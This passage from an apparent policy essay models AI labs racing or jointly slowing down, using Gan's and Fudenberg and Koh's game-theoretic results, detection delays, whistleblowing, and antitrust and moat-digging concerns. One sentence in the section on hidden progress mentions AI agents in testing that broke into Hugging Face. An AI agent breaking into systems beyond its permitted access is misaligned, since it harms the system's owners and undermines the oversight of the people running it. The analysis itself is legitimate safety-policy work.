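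A milder cut has similar results. When one lab goes down to 10% research, its rivals choose 46% and the risk is 68%. The risk would be 52% if all three labs were held to 10%.

We can use Gan's formulas to work out what each lab expects to gain, and to add the case in which two labs slow down and one doesn't. B is again the stake that every surviving lab keeps.

| Labs held to 0.06% research | Research share of the others | Probability of catastrophe | Payoff of a lab that is held | Payoff of a lab that is free |
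|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 75% | – | 0.48B |
| One | 35% | 57% | 0.38B | 1.0B |
| Two | About 5% | 19% | 0.80B | 2.7B |
| Three | – | 6% | 1.6B | – |

If only one lab is careful, its payoff falls by about a fifth because it has almost no chance of winning the prize, while each rival's payoff doubles.

All three labs prefer the bottom row to the top one, but the agreement won't hold without enforcement. The first lab to leave gets 2.7B instead of 1.6B. One of the two remaining labs can then raise its payoff from 0.80B to 1.0B by leaving too, and the last lab gets 0.48B by racing instead of 0.38B by holding back alone.

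The third row is more encouraging for partial agreements. A lone lab outside the deal is almost sure to win, so it can be careful, and its best choice falls from 50% to about 5%. In this model, binding two labs out of three achieves about four fifths of the full reduction in risk. That result depends on the outsider believing that the other two are really holding back, and it fails if there is a second outsider to race against.

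### Why a commitment may persuade rivals

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, whose model of speed and safety spending appeared earlier, are more optimistic about one lab slowing down alone. They find that when a lab credibly commits to slowing down, its rivals slow down too.

The invented two-lab example based on their model shows how this can happen. Each lab spends 23% of its budget on speed. If one lab commits to 10%, the other lab's best choice falls to about 21.5%, because the committed lab is less likely to win soon and less likely to cause a catastrophe if it wins. Its rival has less to fear from losing and can take more time.

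In Gan's model, every lab's safety share is fixed, so a lab that slows down doesn't put the chips it saves into safety. Its rivals respond mainly to the change in competition, which affects them in two ways. If one of three labs drops out, the other two are in a closer contest, so a month's head start adds more to a lab's chance of winning. But each also has a better chance of the prize, and therefore more to lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, these two effects cancel exactly for a small slowdown. With three labs, rivals slow down in response if the prize is more than three times B and speed up if it is less. With two labs, the rival always slows down in response to a small slowdown, while with four, rivals do so only if the prize is more than eight times B.

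The two results mostly agree about direction, since Gan also finds that rivals slow down when one lab makes a large cut. But Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues ask whether rivals respond at all, while Gan asks how close the response comes to that under a rule that binds everyone. A lab that slows down could lead its rivals to do the same and still make the world only a little safer.

### How the threat of a race can hold an agreement together

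Labs in Gan's model choose their pace once, so nobody can punish a lab that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any moment and see what the other has done, so they can keep an agreement without a government or a contract to enforce it.

Each firm's speed can range from zero to full speed. A safety threshold, the level of capability that current safety knowledge can handle, advances at a fixed fraction of full speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more advanced firm passes it, there is a constant chance of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. (The chance can also grow with the firm's distance beyond the threshold, but a constant one is easier to follow.) Pacing here means advancing exactly as fast as the threshold.

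Invented numbers can illustrate the firms' choice. Suppose a month of full-speed work raises a firm's own profit by 10% and lowers its rival's by 9%, and the threshold moves at half of full speed. If both firms pace, each gains 5% a month from its own progress and loses 4.5% from its rival's, so profits grow by 0.5% a month. If both race, profits grow by 1% a month, but the firms risk disaster.

When the hazard is below 0.5% a month, both firms do better racing together than pacing together, so they face no dilemma and no agreement to pace will last. A firm that races always gets at least the payoff from racing together, because a slower rival can only increase its payoff.

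Suppose the hazard is higher, and the leader expects its rival to race whatever happens. Slowing to a safe pace means giving up half a month of its own progress every month, which costs the leader 5% in profit growth. Its rival's progress hurts it equally either way. So the leader slows down only if doing so avoids a hazard of more than 5% a month.

| Hazard beyond the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
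|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a month | Only racing |
| 0.5% to 5% a month | Racing or pacing, depending on what each expects |
| Above 5% a month | Only pacing |

In the middle range, both firms would be better off pacing, but each will pace only if it expects the other to. An announcement such as Amodei's could matter here, because it might change what rivals expect without changing anybody's profits. It would achieve nothing in the top row. If lab heads privately think the danger is small, they have no reason to keep a promise to slow down.

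Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold moved at 80% of full speed, the two limits in the table would fall to 0.2% and 2%, because a firm would give up less by staying within the threshold. Gan's labs respond to better safety methods by going faster. Firms in this model would speed up too, but only as fast as the threshold allows.

In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader gives up its lead by waiting while the firm behind races to catch up, and then both advance together. In one of their examples, the leader is willing to slow down if its rival will pace afterwards. If the rival will keep racing, the same slowdown leaves the leader about 1.5% worse off than racing immediately, so it refuses. An agreement can also come too late, because once capability is far beyond what safety research can handle, the wait is so long that the leader prefers to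 keep going.

### How long can a lab hide its progress?

Labs keep their strongest models private, sometimes for months, so Fudenberg and Koh also study the case where firms no longer see each other's capability at once. Each firm's progress stays hidden until the firm deploys it, after a fixed delay. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race while its rival is still pacing. When the rival finds out, it races too, but the cheater keeps the lead it has built.

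If the hazard in the invented example is 1% a month and firms discount future profits by 2% a month, keeping the agreement is worth about 67 months of current profit to each firm.

| Delay before the rival finds out | Value of cheating, in months of current profit |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 3 months | 57 |
| 6 months | 65 |
| 12 months | 81 |

Cheating starts to pay when the delay is just under seven months. At a hazard of 2% a month, the agreement would survive a delay of up to 19 months, and at 0.75% only three and a half. The less dangerous the firms think AI is, the faster they have to catch each other. (Above the 5% limit, pacing can survive any delay, though once progress is hidden, racing remains possible as well.)

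This is the best argument for embedded evaluators. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator such as METR could tell the other labs about internal progress before deployment, which would shorten or remove the delay. The Accord's auditors would not do this by default, because companies don't have to publish the auditors' findings. Published pretraining losses would help only if labs measured them on the same text and reported them promptly. Even then, a lab could cheat by leaving out a model.

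Rivals also need to avoid false alarms. In the equilibrium that sustains pacing in the middle range, a single detected breach leads both firms to race forever. A false rumor of a secret training run could have the same effect on real labs, so an evaluator who can disprove it may be as valuable as one who catches a cheat.

The model leaves out several factors that matter for an agreement to slow down. In the model, developing AI costs nothing, so no firm needs investors and none can lose funding by slowing down. No third firm can enter, and safety research advances at the same speed whatever the firms spend. Hidden AI systems are also harmless in the model until a firm deploys them, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing.

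### Staff who report a breach, and staff who leave

Agreements to slow down are helped by the difficulty of keeping people quiet. Suppose 20 people know that a lab is secretly racing, and each has a 1% chance every month of telling an evaluator or taking the news to a rival. The chance that the secret lasts six months is about 30%. If 200 people know, it is close to zero. A large training run needs many engineers, so movement between labs could often keep the delay in detection below the limit in the example.

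This protection could weaken if AI does more of the research, because a lab would then need to tell fewer people. By the same calculation, a secret shared by five people has a 74% chance of lasting six months. The protection also depends on staff being willing to talk. OpenAI's October firings, whatever the reason for them, may have made its employees more reluctant to speak to outsiders. California's whistleblower law protects reports of a catastrophic danger, but a lab could break a promise to slow down without creating a danger specific enough to qualify.

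A lab that keeps its promise to slow down may lose researchers as a result. A capability researcher whose project is on hold can take their tacit knowledge to a lab outside the agreement. That lab can also offer more valuable shares. In Gan's model, a lab that is free to race expects 0.48B when all three labs race and 2.7B when the other two hold back, so its shares would be worth more than five times as much. An agreement among the signatories not to hire from each other wouldn't bind the outside lab, and it would be legally risky. In 2010 the US Justice Department made six technology companies, including Google and Apple, end agreements not to solicit each other's staff.

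### Know-how and money outside the agreement

A lab that hasn't agreed to slow down can still learn from those that have, through distillation, papers and products. But if it relies on copying, it also slows down when there is less to copy, so this learning doesn't make a slowdown pointless.

In the previous section's invented example, the leader and the follower each gain 3 points of capability a month, but the follower gets 2 of its 3 points by copying. Suppose the follower is a lab outside the agreement to slow down. If the leaders slow to 2 points a month, the outsider gradually slows too, though after a year it is still gaining 2.3 points a month. If the leaders slow to half a point a month, the outsider overtakes them after about 15 months.

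So the leaders can slow down for a long time without losing first place, as long as they don't move slower than the outsider could move alone. A longer pause needs the outsider's agreement, which is why Amodei's third step includes China. Better security would also help, because an outsider that can copy less catches up more slowly. But the labs would then have to separate what they share for safety from what they keep secret, and some methods belong in both groups.

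It is harder to stop money from moving. The same fivefold rise in value that would attract researchers to an outsider would also attract investors. Some of them might already own shares in the signatories and want a cheap bet on the agreement failing. An outsider would still need chips, which only a few companies supply. Nvidia signed the Accord, but the Accord doesn't limit whom Nvidia sells to, and a chip maker earns more if a new lab joins the race.

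An investor who expected the agreement to last might accept slower growth from its members, because in Gan's model each member is worth more than three times as much under a common rule as in a race. Almost all of that increase comes from a lower risk of catastrophe, so an investor who thinks the risk is small would expect little benefit from the delay.

### Would an agreement break competition law?

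American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to develop products more slowly could easily be one. Governments have good reason to be suspicious of such agreements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled without admitting it. AI labs would be slowing down to improve safety, but a court would still consider what customers had lost.

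Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging".

Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that the companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer some protection. Gan cites Justice Department guidance on one of these, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. For joint research and standard-setting that qualify, courts weigh the benefits against the harm to competition instead of treating the agreement as automatically illegal.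 Shared tests for deceptive models would fit these categories fairly well. A cap on every lab's research would be harder to defend, and an agreement on prices would be indefensible.

Labs could also avoid the competition-law problem by pacing without an agreement. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces because it sees its rival pacing, and competition law generally doesn't forbid a company to respond to what it sees. But for this to work, real labs would have to exchange information about unreleased models, and a court might treat private exchanges between rivals as evidence of a secret deal. Reports from an independent evaluator would look less suspicious. A limit set by law would carry the least legal risk, since companies may legally lobby for one together. It would also bind labs that didn't want to sign an agreement.

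### Does a slowdown protect the leaders?

Many critics share the "moat-digging" objection. If everyone slows down by the same amount, the leader stays ahead, and small companies may struggle to pay for evaluators and auditors that a giant can easily afford. Karpf notes that the proposal came from the head of the leading company. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let labs do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is what a critic would expect the leader to want.

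Karpf agrees that commercial incentives make the dangers worse, and thinks an unregulated race for market share is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. A government could address much of that objection by setting the limits in public and giving the leading labs no say in who may compete.

The effects of a limit also depend on which labs it slows. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader loses its lead under pacing because the firm behind may go at full speed until it catches up. A rule that applied only to frontier models would work in the same way, leaving new companies free to improve until they reached the frontier. It would protect leaders less than a rule that slowed everyone equally. It would also bring more labs to the frontier, which raises the danger if each lab there adds its own risk, as in Gan's calculations with a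 fixed amount of danger per lab. If the danger comes only from the most capable model, as Fudenberg and Koh assume, letting others catch up does not reduce safety.

Leaders would probably still benefit from such a rule, since they too would be less likely to suffer a catastrophe. Their support is therefore weak evidence that a proposal is good. A better test is whether they would accept a version that let their rivals catch up.
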